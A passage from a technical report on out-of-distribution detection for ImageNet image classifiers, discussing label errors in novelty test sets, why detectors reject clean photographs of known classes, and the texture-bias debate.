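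The broader "full-spectrum" tests have the same weakness. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 images in ImageNetV2, the newer sample of photographs, and at least 456 of the 30,000 renditions in ImageNet-R have wrong labels. They did not count how many of these show no known class.

### Which of those photographs are novel?

Rozumnyi and colleagues started from 2,597 validation photographs that the ReImageNet annotators had not assigned to any class. The annotators had marked 474 as showing no ImageNet class and 2,123 as uncertain, without suggesting what the pictures showed.

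Two new annotators examined each photograph independently. They had a description written by the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the closest known classes according to another model, and a list of classes that people often confuse with the original label. To call an image novel, they had to name what it showed and be sure that no known object was visible anywhere. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and they kept the image only if all three agreed.

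| Original ReImageNet mark | Photographs | Novel | Known | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet class | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

Even among the photographs that the earlier annotators had confidently marked as showing no known class, fewer than half proved to be novel. Part of the disagreement may arise because ReImageNet requires labels only for objects that stand out at first sight, whereas the new check counted a photograph as novel only if no known object appeared anywhere in it.

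The 655 novel photographs make up the Fi-ImageNet-1k test set and show 522 different things. One is a Denison barb, a striped freshwater fish that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. In 358 of the photographs, the object is a close relative of the labeled class, such as another breed or a related species.

Even with its best detector, EVA02-L accepts 65.0% of the set but only 16.9% of NINCO. The set is small, but this adds an uncertainty of less than four points either way, which is too little to explain the gap. The way the photographs were selected probably explains much of it. Human checkers approved every one as an example of a known class when ImageNet was assembled, so the set consists of novel images that people had already mistaken for known classes.

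Close relatives are only part of the difficulty, because the other photographs in Fi-ImageNet-1k are also harder to reject than NINCO as a whole. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight vision-language models, which match a picture against written class names, and scored each image with a counterpart of MSP. On average, the models accepted 83.1% of the close relatives and 75.6% of the other Fi-ImageNet-1k photographs, compared with 60.9% of NINCO.

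Fi-ImageNet-1k is therefore a poor measure of how often a detector would accept an ordinary novel photograph. But its images are part of the validation set, so it is useful for measuring how often a detector correctly rejects a photograph that the benchmark counts as known.

### An estimate of how many "false" rejections are correct

No published study appears to give the proportion of recorded errors that are real, so the figures here are this report's own estimate. Rozumnyi and colleagues removed the 655 novel and 980 ambiguous photographs from the validation set, then set their threshold to accept 95% of the remaining 48,365. At that threshold, a detector rejects about 2,418 photographs of known classes.

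The best detector for each of the eight networks rejects between about 20% (on ResNet-50) and 36% (on the strongest network) of the 655 novel photographs, or 130 to 233 photographs. Adding these correct rejections to the 2,418 false ones gives a total of 2,548 to 2,651, of which about 5% to 9% are correct. On this estimate, more than nine in ten rejections of validation photographs are real errors.

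The common scores on ResNet-50 fall below this range. The energy score rejects 11.1% of the novel photographs (about 73), which make up 3% of its rejections. MSP rejects 14.2% (about 93), which make up just under 4% of its rejections.

The estimate ignores the 980 ambiguous photographs, which are its largest source of uncertainty. Some are too degraded to judge, and others show an object that the annotators could see but not identify. If all 980 were novel and detectors rejected them as often as the 655, correct rejections would rise to between 12% and 19% of the total. The ReImageNet annotators may also have assigned a known class to some photographs that show none, and those would raise the figure further.

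Two other assumptions shift the estimate in the opposite direction, but by less. The estimate uses the best detector for each network, chosen after the results were known. It also uses a threshold set on the cleaned photographs. A benchmark that sets its threshold on all 50,000 photographs would have a slightly lower threshold, because the novel photographs tend to have low scores, and would therefore reject slightly fewer of the novel photographs.

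Detectors do respond to novelty in this set, rejecting 5% of the known photographs and 20% to 36% of the novel ones. But only 1.3% of the validation photographs are novel, so they make up just 5% to 9% of all rejections. A gallery row of ten randomly chosen rejections would contain, on average, less than one mislabelled photograph that could pass for a detector's mistake, such as the cloudy sky labelled "wool". Wrong labels are therefore unlikely to explain why detectors reject photographs of known classes.

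### Should a detector flag new classes or likely mistakes?

So far, rejecting a photograph of a known class has counted as an error whether or not the classifier labeled it correctly. Some researchers disagree. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) distinguish two goals. In new-class detection, a detector should reject an image only if its class was absent from training, whereas in failure detection it should reject any image that the classifier mislabels.

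New-class detectors and failure detectors should both reject novel images and accept known images that the classifier gets right. They differ on known images that the classifier gets wrong. If a network labels a photograph of a beagle as a basset hound, a new-class detector should accept the image because both breeds are known, but a failure detector should reject it because the label is wrong.

The argument for failure detection is that a user who acts on a wrong label suffers the same harm whether the correct class was missing from the list or the classifier chose badly from it. Yang and colleagues observe that earlier work often justified new-class detection as a way to prevent such failures, although its benchmarks do not measure them. They cite four papers from 2022 and 2023 that argue for failure detection instead, and report that all four found recent detectors no better than MSP at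 catching failures.

New-class detection suits other purposes better, such as collecting photographs of unfamiliar things so that a classifier can learn new categories. Misclassified photographs of a known class, such as beagles, don't help with that. New-class detection also gives each image a fixed correct answer, "accept" or "reject". In failure detection, the correct answer for the same photograph can change when an engineer replaces the network, which makes it hard to compare detectors across networks.

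Label errors cause more trouble for failure detection than for new-class detection, because any wrong label can turn a correct prediction into a recorded failure, whereas in new-class detection a wrong label matters only if the photograph shows no known class. When Volkov and colleagues relabelled the photographs, EVA02-L's accuracy hardly changed, going from 91.33% to 91.38%. But about 1,400 of its roughly 4,200 recorded mistakes, or a third, were correct under the new labels. A similar number of predictions must have gone from right to wrong, since the total stayed almost the same. A failure-detection benchmark that uses the old labels would therefore score many decisions incorrectly.

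This report counts errors by the new-class definition because the standard benchmarks use it. Under the other definition, many recorded false rejections would count as correct, especially for MSP, whose rejections seem to include many photographs that the network misclassifies.

### Separating new classes from new styles

Yang and colleagues built the ImageNet-OOD test set to find out what detectors respond to. They took its images from ImageNet-21k to keep differences in style small, since the makers of ImageNet-21k collected photographs the same way as for ImageNet-1k.

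They removed every known class and every category above or below one in WordNet. They also removed all living things, because WordNet's categories for them overlap in ways that its tree does not record. The "herbivore" category, for example, contains photographs of cattle, a known class, but the tree does not connect the two. Then they dropped classes that might count as variants of a known one. They spent about 20 hours choosing 637 classes that people can tell apart from the known ones by eye, and another six hours looking for mislabelled images. The resulting dataset has 31,807 photographs.

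ImageNet-OOD excludes living things, so it has none of the animals that resemble a known species, which make up many of the hardest novel images. This may help explain why EVA02-L's lowest FPR@95 on ImageNet-OOD, 18.8%, is close to the 16.9% on NINCO. Rozumnyi and colleagues also worry about differences in style in both sets, but ImageNet-OOD was collected the same way as ImageNet and is still far easier than Fi-ImageNet-1k, so a common source is not enough to make a test set hard.

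To compare the effects of content and style, Yang and colleagues used ImageNet-R, which shows known classes as drawings, toys and other renditions. They divided these images and the images of novel objects into 100 groups by distance from the nearest ImageNet-1k photograph, as measured by a separate network trained on other photographs without labels. At similar distances, the energy score, ReAct and ViM (which combines features with logits) were better at flagging the renditions than the novel objects, so they responded more strongly to unfamiliar style than to unfamiliar content. This result depends on the separate network's distance measure, and that measure may not weigh style and content equally.

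Zooming in on a clean photograph of a known class can greatly lower its score on some detectors, even when the classifier remains almost certain of the right answer. In one example, ResNet-50 recognised an ostrich with a confidence near 100%, and all the detectors tested scored the photograph above 99% of the novel images in ImageNet-OOD. After the researchers zoomed in on the ostrich, ResNet-50's confidence was still 98%, and MSP still scored the photograph above 95.3% of the novel images. The energy score, however, placed it above only 83.7%, and ViM and ReAct placed it above about 61%. One example cannot show how often this happens.

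Yang and colleagues also ran the detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. These networks had learned no classes and so had no basis for calling anything known, and the researchers expected every AUROC to be near 50%. The AUROC for ImageNet-OOD was near chance, but the detectors flagged blurred images as novel and treated noisy images and the renditions in ImageNet-R as known. The scores can therefore depend on simple image properties even without training. This effect cannot explain the results for renditions on trained networks, because trained networks rate renditions as less familiar than ordinary photographs and the random ones rated them as more familiar.

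The table gives average AUROCs for 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k. ASH-B is one version of ASH. The first three columns of results show how well each detector separates known images from novel ones, and the last shows how well it separates correctly classified images from all others.

| Detector | Validation photographs vs. OpenImage-O | Validation photographs vs. ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs. ImageNet-OOD | Failure detection, validation photographs and ImageNet-OOD |
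|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% | 86.9% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% | 83.1% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% | 82.5% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% | 81.0% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 35.0% | 65.7% |

On OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source, four of the newer detectors beat MSP by three to more than five points. On ImageNet-OOD their advantage shrinks to less than one point or disappears. When the known images are renditions, every detector does worse than chance. A rendition of a known class outranks a photograph of a novel class only 48% of the time with MSP and 36% with ViM. A system that has to handle both drawings and photographs would therefore reject many known images before it caught most of the novel ones.

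Yang and colleagues conclude that recent detectors bring little practical benefit over MSP, but later results suggest that this depends on the network. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the best AUROC is 74.2% on ResNet-50, compared with 71.8% for MSP, and 84.2% on EVA02-L, compared with 74.4% for MSP. The best detector in both cases is a variant of Mahalanobis++, which appeared after Yang and colleagues made their comparison. They also tested only convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k.

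The maximum logit is slightly better than MSP at finding new classes in ImageNet-OOD and clearly worse at finding failures, although novel images count as targets in both tasks. The researchers found that the two scores ranked novel images almost the same, and that MSP ranked correctly classified photographs slightly higher. The maximum logit gained its advantage on new classes by giving higher ranks to misclassified photographs of known classes.

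The maximum logit therefore improves on this test almost entirely by making fewer false rejections, rather than by recognising novelty better. This helps someone looking for new classes, because the misclassified photographs show known classes. MSP is better for catching misclassifications, because it is more likely to reject those photographs.

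## Why is a clean photograph of a known class rejected?

Most rejected validation photographs show a known class, so something in the network or the score makes them look novel. Two explanations follow from how a classifier computes its logits. The photograph may contain too little of what the network associates with its class, so that every logit is low, or it may fit several known classes about equally well, so that no class gets much of the probability.

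### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argued that detectors based on logits work mainly because novel images lack familiar features. On this view, the network does not detect anything new in a novel image. The argument starts with the logit formula given earlier, written out for one class:

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_j W_{kj}\,a_j.$$

Each feature $a_j$ responds to a pattern the network learned in training. If the weight $W_{kj}$ is positive, the pattern raises the logit for class $k$. A photograph gets a high logit for a class when it activates many features with positive weights for that class. A novel object usually activates fewer such features for any one class, so its largest logit is lower. The network may have no feature for what is distinctive about the object, because telling the known classes apart did not require one.

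If so, novel images should have shorter feature vectors, since every active feature adds to the length. Dietterich and Guyer cite earlier studies that found this. To find the reason, they trained a convolutional network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted the features that exceeded a threshold in each test image. With a threshold of 1, images of the six known classes had about 10 active features on average, and images of the other four had about 6. Known images had more active features at every threshold except the very lowest.

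They then used PASCAL VOC, a dataset in which annotators outlined each object, to check whether the missing features belong to the object or to its surroundings. They trained a classifier on eight of its classes, such as dogs and trains, with about 295,000 ImageNet photographs added, and kept seven other classes as novel. In each test photograph of a known class, they replaced the object with a heavily blurred copy and left the background sharp. Any feature that the blur weakened must depend at least partly on the object.

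For each novel photograph, every feature's contribution to the top logit was compared with its average contribution in known photographs of the predicted class. In the photograph with the lowest top logit, the features that depend on the object lowered the logit by about 7.5 in total. Features that normally respond to the object and count toward the class accounted for 6.2 of this. The same kind of feature explained nearly all the variation in the top logit across the 857 novel photographs.

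Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, studied a small network trained on four CIFAR-10 classes. In the early layers, which respond to edges and simple patterns, images of the other six classes produced much the same peak activations as images of the known classes. The two groups separated only in the later layers.

### Three predictions

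Dietterich and Guyer predicted from the hypothesis, as one of three predictions, that hiding part of a known object should lower its logits and may get it flagged as novel. They tested this with the blurred PASCAL photographs. The maximum logit separated sharp known photographs from novel ones with an AUROC of 67.1%. When the blurred versions replaced the sharp known photographs, the AUROC fell to 54.0%, close to chance. The novel photographs were the same both times, so the whole drop came from lower scores for known objects.

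This is good evidence that missing features can cause false rejections, but the blur removed most of the object's visible structure, and a clean photograph of a plain mug is missing far less.

They also predicted that training on extra classes would help, because it should produce more specific features. They chose ten known and ten novel classes from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Adding the remaining 80 classes to the training data raised the AUROC of the maximum logit from 75.7% to 88.6%, even though the score still used only the ten known classes. The result fits the hypothesis, but most other accounts of detection would also predict that better features help.

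The remaining prediction was that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis score. A logit weights each feature to suit its class, whereas the Mahalanobis score measures distance in the same way for all classes. On a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet-1k, the maximum logit reached 81.8% on an easier set of novel classes and 73.2% on a harder one, compared with 63.5% and 51.5% for the Mahalanobis score.

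The later paper *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) gives another reason for the poor Mahalanobis results, which is that feature vectors can vary in length much more than the score's statistical model assumes. On SwinV2-B, a transformer with this problem, the score accepted 58.2% of NINCO images at the standard threshold. On a less accurate transformer whose feature lengths met this assumption well, it accepted 31.3%. The Mahalanobis score can therefore fail because its statistical model fits the features badly, whether or not familiar features matter.

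### What a plain photograph might lack

The hypothesis is about novel images, but a logit depends only on how active the features are, so a clean image of a known class can also score low. Suppose the logit for "coffee mug" gets 3 points from a visible handle, 3 from a rim, 2 from a glossy surface and 2 from a table underneath. A glossy mug on a kitchen table scores 10. A matt mug on a white background, with its handle turned away, scores 3. A novel object with a rim and a glossy surface scores 5, so the maximum logit ranks it as more familiar than the matt mug.

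Real features rarely correspond so neatly to parts we can name. Dietterich and Guyer note that one feature can combine several patterns, some of which must be present and others absent. A known object that activates few of its class's features still gets a low score.

A small object can produce weaker features even when all its parts are visible. ResNet-50 computes each feature at 49 positions, in a seven-by-seven grid, and then averages the values. If an object covers 28 positions and activates a feature at 3.5 in each, with zero elsewhere, the average is 2. If the same object covers only 7 positions, the average is 0.5. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) mentions in passing that smaller versions of an object often get smaller logits, but gives no measurements.

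In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) argue that the averaging discards useful information about how strongly a feature peaks and how much it varies across the image. They either replaced each average with the maximum over all positions or added a multiple of the standard deviation to the average. On Swin-B, adding the standard deviation reduced the average FPR@95 of nearest-neighbour distance from 69.1% to 37.2%, while using the maximum reduced it only to 66.7%. On ResNet-50, adding the standard deviation to SCALE gave a relative reduction of about 8%.

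These results show that the average omits information that helps separate known images from novel ones, but not that small objects benefit, because FPR@95 does not indicate which known photographs are rejected.

The effect of a plain background is less clear. It removes objects such as a table or saucer that would have raised the score, but it also removes distracting objects. A banana that fills the frame against a white wall may activate all the usual banana features. In the PASCAL experiment, blurring only the object brought detection close to chance, so the sharp background did little to keep the scores up. This suggests that detail on the object matters more than detail in the background. Blurring the background while keeping the object sharp would test this directly.

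### Is a short feature vector a sign of novelty?

The length of the feature vector, or feature norm, affects every logit. If $w_k$ is the row of weights for class $k$ and $\hat a$ is the feature vector rescaled to length one, then

$$z_k = \lVert a \rVert_2 \,(w_k \cdot \hat a) + b_k.$$

Halving the length of the feature vector while keeping its direction halves every logit, apart from the constant term. It also halves the gaps between logits, which lowers MSP. Halving the logits of 10, 5 and 5 from the earlier example lowers MSP from 0.987 to 0.859. A photograph that activates its features weakly is therefore more likely to be rejected under MSP, the maximum logit and the energy score.

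Several studies support the idea that unfamiliar images have short vectors. Wang and colleagues found longer vectors for known images than for novel ones on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of bird species. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) cites reports that vector length tracks image quality in face recognition, so a poor picture of a known face would also have a short vector. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) reports that longer vectors on CIFAR-10 also tended to point in more typical directions. An atypical picture of a known class might then look unfamiliar in both the direction and the length of its vector.

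On ImageNet, however, the length seems to indicate unusual style more than new classes. Wang and colleagues compared MSP with the maximum logit, which is more sensitive to length, on a ResNet-50. The table gives the AUROC for separating ordinary validation photographs from each of four other collections.

| Collection to separate from ordinary photographs | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| Novel classes, easier set (SSB-easy) | 80.2% | 80.3% |
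| Novel classes, harder set (SSB-hard) | 75.0% | 75.1% |
| Corrupted photographs of known classes (ImageNet-C) | 64.6% | 67.9% |
| Renditions of known classes (ImageNet-R) | 80.5% | 86.7% |

The maximum logit gains almost nothing on novel classes, although known objects in the two SSB sets may hide part of its advantage. It clearly does better at detecting drawings and other renditions. Wang and colleagues count this as a success because they also want to detect changes of style. Under the definition used here, those images are known, so a detector that separates them more sharply from ordinary photographs is likely to reject more known images wrongly.

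Other networks do not show the pattern. Müller and Hein conclude that the link between novelty and short vectors does not hold generally, and that the earlier evidence came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. Rabinowitz and colleagues reached a similar view after comparing contradictory studies. The recent detector PostMax divides the maximum logit by the feature norm, which helps only if novel images have longer vectors than known ones. It beat the plain maximum logit in most of their comparisons. They also cite earlier results in which some known classes had longer vectors than novel images and others had shorter ones, and conclude that no single rule about length works for every class.

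The Mahalanobis score can even rate an image as known because its vector is short. On SwinV2-B, Müller and Hein found that images with short vectors scored as known and images with long vectors scored as novel, whether or not they belonged to a known class. They attribute this to large differences in average vector length between classes. The effect also helps explain why the score often accepts plain black or single-colour test images, which have little variation in colour and so tend to produce weak activations and short vectors.

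One detector could therefore reject a plain photograph of a known class that another accepts. If the photograph has a short feature vector, the energy score will tend to reject it, while the Mahalanobis score on a network like SwinV2-B will tend to accept it. Rescaling all feature vectors to length one removes the effect of length on the Mahalanobis distance.

Distance scores can also lead a detector to reject atypical images of known classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes an oddly written "5" that a network took for a "0". The detector flagged it as novel because few training images lay near it, although the closest group of features belonged to the digit 5. A detector could similarly reject an ImageNet photograph taken from an unusual angle, even with strong features, but this example involves only digits.

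Misclassification can increase the distance further. COSTARR, the detector that Rabinowitz and colleagues propose, compares an image with the average for the class that the network predicted. If the prediction is wrong, the comparison uses the wrong average and the score drops. They consider this a possible advantage because it also flags wrong labels, but it causes false rejections when the goal is to detect new classes.

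### Why novel images can also have very strong features

One well-known finding seems to contradict the Familiarity Hypothesis. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) measured the average activation of every penultimate feature in ResNet-50. For ImageNet photographs, the averages were nearly the same across features. For novel photographs, they varied widely, and some were abnormally high. Capping every activation at 1.0 reduced the energy score's average FPR@95 from 58.4% to 31.4% over four collections of novel photographs.

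The researchers suggest that batch normalisation is partly responsible for the abnormal peaks. It rescales the network's activations using averages and variances recorded on the training images, and those values do not suit novel images. When the researchers used values computed from a batch of novel images, the peaks disappeared. But networks trained with two other kinds of normalisation had similar peaks, so batch normalisation cannot be the only cause.

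Both findings can be true, because an image can activate few features but activate one of them very strongly. For example, a toy network could have ten features, each with a weight of 1 for the predicted class, and cap each activation at 1, as in ReAct.

| Image | Active features | Vector length | Logit | Logit after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary known photograph | Eight at 1 | 2.8 | 8 | 8 |
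| Novel image | One at 6, one at 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Known photograph with few features | Three at 2.5 | 4.3 | 7.5 | 3 |

The novel image has only two active features, yet its vector is the longest and its logit is not far below that of the ordinary photograph. The cap removes most of the strong feature's contribution, leaving something closer to a count of active features, the quantity that should separate the two groups under the Familiarity Hypothesis. The studies also used different images. ReAct's novel photographs were plants, scenes and textures, and Dietterich and Guyer's CIFAR-10 count used held-out classes from the same dataset.

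The known photograph with few features (last row) scores almost as high as the ordinary one before the cap, but much lower after it. A threshold set to accept 95% of known photographs might then reject it. Djurisic and colleagues' LTS would also penalise it, because LTS lowers the score when a few features carry most of the activation. The table shows only that such a rejection is possible, because it assumes that a sparse known photograph has a few strong features instead of many weak ones.

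Rabinowitz and colleagues also found that features whose weights for a class are close to zero have little effect on that class's logit, even if an image activates them in an unusual way. For one ImageNet class on Hiera-H, a large transformer, validation photographs had an average logit of 8.96, and the NINCO images most confidently placed in the class averaged 8.14. The two groups were hard to separate by logit, but their feature vectors looked different. COSTARR, which also compares the full feature vectors, gave them average scores of 0.647 and 0.369, respectively.

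The hypothesis therefore describes what a logit-based score measures better than what the network contains. The features contain some evidence that an image is novel, but the final layer discards much of it.

### Doubt between known classes

A photograph can be full of familiar features and still get a low MSP, if those features fit several classes. Suppose that a clear picture of a dog gets logits of 10, 9.8, 9.5 and 9.4 for four similar breeds, and that all other logits are low enough to ignore. The softmax divides the probability among the four:

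$$s_{\text{MSP}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.2} + e^{-0.5} + e^{-0.6}} \approx 0.34.$$

If the threshold is 0.38, the detector rejects the dog. Now take a novel image with a top logit of 6 and five others at 3. Its features are weaker, but one class is clearly ahead:

$$s_{\text{MSP}} = \frac{1}{1 + 5e^{-3}} \approx 0.80.$$

The detector accepts the novel image. The maximum logit would instead rank the dog higher, at 10 against 6 for the novel image, and so would the energy score, at 11.1 against 6.2. Uncertainty between breeds raises the dog's energy score, which would be only 10.0 if one breed had a logit of 10 and the rest were negligible.

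The next table adds a known object with few visible features, which has one logit of 5 and three of 2. It also shows how MSP changes if the remaining classes all have logits of 0.

| Image | MSP, other logits negligible | MSP, other logits at 0 | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog of uncertain breed | 0.34 | 0.33 | 10 |
| Novel image | 0.80 | 0.27 | 6 |
| Known object with few visible features | 0.87 | 0.13 | 5 |

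The dog's MSP hardly changes, because its four large logits outweigh everything else. The other two scores fall sharply because nearly a thousand unrelated classes, each adding very little, together take most of the probability. MSP can therefore reject a photograph either because a few classes fit it well or because no class fits it strongly, while the maximum logit can reject it only for the second reason.

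In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) made a general argument that covers the dog example. CIFAR-10 has ten fairly distinct classes, whereas many ImageNet classes look alike. They argued that a classifier spreads its probability over similar classes, so MSP wrongly flags known images whose exact class is hard to determine. They proposed using the maximum logit instead.

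On CIFAR-10, where the argument predicts little benefit, the average AUROC was 90.08% for MSP and 90.22% for the maximum logit. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, using the maximum logit instead of MSP raised the AUROC from 80% to 87% on Textures, from 79% to 83% on Places365 and from 75% to 77% on LSUN, another scene dataset. These results fit the argument but do not establish why the maximum logit does better. It could also improve the AUROC by giving novel images lower scores, and its largest gain is on textures, which may produce weak logits for every class.

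The ImageNet-OOD comparison described earlier is better evidence. The maximum logit's small advantage there came from misclassified photographs of known classes, where the classifier is most likely to give several classes similar scores.

Average logit patterns can hide such cases. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) sorted the logits of a model trained on images and text. Images of known classes typically had one high logit followed by much lower ones, while novel images had a flatter profile. Their score, LogitGap, is the average difference between the largest logit and the next ones. With only the four largest logits, the dog scores 0.43 and the novel image scores 3, so the dog looks more novel. With all 1,000, the large gaps to unrelated classes dominate the average, and the dog scores higher as long as those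 classes have similar logits in both images.

### Photographs with several correct labels

Li and colleagues tested the effect of doubt using real ImageNet photographs. They used the ReaL labels to find validation images that fit more than one known class, such as a picture of two different objects. They ran two ResNets and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet-1k, and a much larger transformer pretrained on internet images.

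The photographs with several labels had clearly higher average uncertainty than other known photographs on a variety of scores. When Li and colleagues tested how well scores separated them from the novel images in ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 60%. By contrast, MSP averaged about 80% for the convolutional networks in the earlier ImageNet-OOD comparison, which counted all validation photographs as known.

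The ReImageNet annotators found more than one known class in a third of the validation photographs. Photographs with more than one known class probably make up a disproportionate share of the false rejections. The test does not give that share because AUROC does not measure rejections at the standard threshold.

Uncertainty about the label may not be the only reason for the low scores. When two objects share a photograph, each covers fewer positions in the grid that the network averages, so the features of both may be weaker. A picture of a single object with two valid names would separate the two effects, because the object could fill the frame while its label remained uncertain.

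### Which explanation fits plain photographs?

Doubt between classes cannot by itself explain why a detector rejects a plain photograph of an object that resembles no other known class. The multi-label test even suggests the opposite pattern for backgrounds, since photographs with several objects tend to be busier than photographs with one. Doubt is also a poor explanation for the rejections in the LTS galleries, because LTS uses the energy score, and several high logits close together raise the energy.

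Missing features could explain why MSP, the maximum logit and the energy score reject plain photographs. This explanation works best for an object that is small in the frame, partly hidden or short of surface detail, and less well for a large, detailed object on a white background, which may have all the features needed for its class. If missing features are the cause, rejected photographs should have lower maximum logits than accepted photographs of the same class, and fewer active features that contribute to those logits. This prediction remains untested on ImageNet, because the supporting feature counts come from CIFAR and the blurring results come from PASCAL.

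The two causes can occur together. A mug with its handle hidden has fewer features that count toward "coffee mug" and is harder to tell from "cup", a separate ImageNet class. Suppose the handle adds 3 to the logit for "coffee mug" and nothing to the one for "cup". With the handle visible, the logits are 10 and 7, and MSP is 0.95. With the handle hidden, both are 7, and MSP is 0.50. The maximum logit falls from 10 to 7, but the energy falls only from 10.05 to 7.69, because "cup" contributes more to the energy when the two logits are equal.

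## Is texture the cause?

Texture is a popular explanation because it would account for both errors, but the evidence points to a smaller role. If a network recognises objects mainly by their surface pattern, a smooth mug gives it little to work with, while a novel object with zebra-like stripes gives it plenty. Djurisic and colleagues mention texture bias when they discuss the failures in their galleries. Removing texture does make networks less sure of known objects, but removing the contours of the objects' parts has a larger effect, and some detectors accept images with no texture.

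### Where the claim comes from

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether convolutional networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface appearance of another, to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict. One shows a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Human observers and four networks trained on ImageNet then sorted the images into 16 everyday categories.

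Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time, and the other three networks did so 57.1% to 82.8% of the time. These figures exclude a substantial share of the images, which both people and networks found hard to recognise.

A surface pattern alone can produce a high MSP. Given an image of only a patch of elephant skin, with no outline of an elephant, ResNet-50 assigned "Indian elephant" a probability of 81.4%.

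Geirhos and colleagues also tested BagNets, networks that combine evidence from small squares of an image without using how the squares fit together. With squares of only 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet's top five predictions included the right class for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Small squares evidently contain a lot of information about the class, but an ordinary network processes the whole image, so it does not have to rely on them as much.

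To test whether training could change this preference, the researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. If reliance on texture causes detection errors, the shape-trained network should make fewer of them, but none of the studies discussed so far tested a detector on it. It also classified images better than the ordinary network under almost every distortion except blur, which removes fine surface detail. Training a network to use shape may not help it with photographs that lack such detail.

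### The 2025 re-examination

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the repainted images gave texture an unfair advantage. The texture included colour and pieces of contour, and it covered the whole picture, including the background. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

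The point about coverage also matters for detectors. ResNet-50 averages its features over 49 positions, and its final layer is linear, so the logit for class $k$ is an average too:

$$z_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{j=1}^{49} z_k^{(j)}.$$

Here $z_k^{(j)}$ is the logit that the final layer would compute from position $j$ alone. If a pattern fills the frame and gives some class a logit of 4 at every position, the average is 4. If a mug covers 12 positions, with a logit of 12 at each and zero elsewhere, the average is only 2.9, although the evidence is three times as strong where the mug appears. A close-up of cloth could therefore outscore a small mug even if the network had no preference for texture over shape.

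Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. They took 800 ImageNet photographs from the same kind of everyday categories. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape. Using a 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape (the contours of an object's parts). They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

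| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |

Every network's performance fell most when the researchers disrupted local shape. They concluded that ImageNet networks are not inherently biased towards texture, and that the older experiment may have measured a reliance on local shape.

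The comparison is uneven, though, because in the researchers' measurements on ImageNet photographs, this kind of filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Removing more texture might have reduced accuracy more. However, the same kind of filter substantially reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks trained on aerial photographs, so it is strong enough to reveal a reliance on texture.

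The disagreement is partly about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repeated patterns and fine surface detail, and treat the contours of parts as local shape. The edge of a zebra's stripe could reasonably count as texture or local shape.

The 79.5% for the ResNet-50 with basic training is the most relevant figure for false rejections. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5, summed over all the ImageNet classes in that category. Smoothing the texture therefore left the network wrong or unsure on about a fifth of the photographs it had recognised before. MSP tends to fall when the network is less confident, so a lack of texture could plausibly cause some false rejections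 even if local shape matters more.

The effect may be larger for the photographs that detectors reject. Burgert and colleagues mostly picked the images that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, which can lose some evidence and still be recognisable. A smaller loss could make a detector reject a photograph that is already close to the threshold. The experiment did not compute detection scores, so it cannot show how many photographs would cross the threshold.

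### Striped photographs and zebras

The best-known evidence on whether texture makes detectors accept novel images comes from the "striped" category of the Textures dataset. Li and colleagues found that MSP, the maximum logit, the energy score and entropy (a measure of how widely the probability is spread) all performed close to chance on it. ResNet-50 was often highly confident about these images, and the pattern held for both ResNets and vision transformers. This looks like a clear case of a familiar texture misleading a network.

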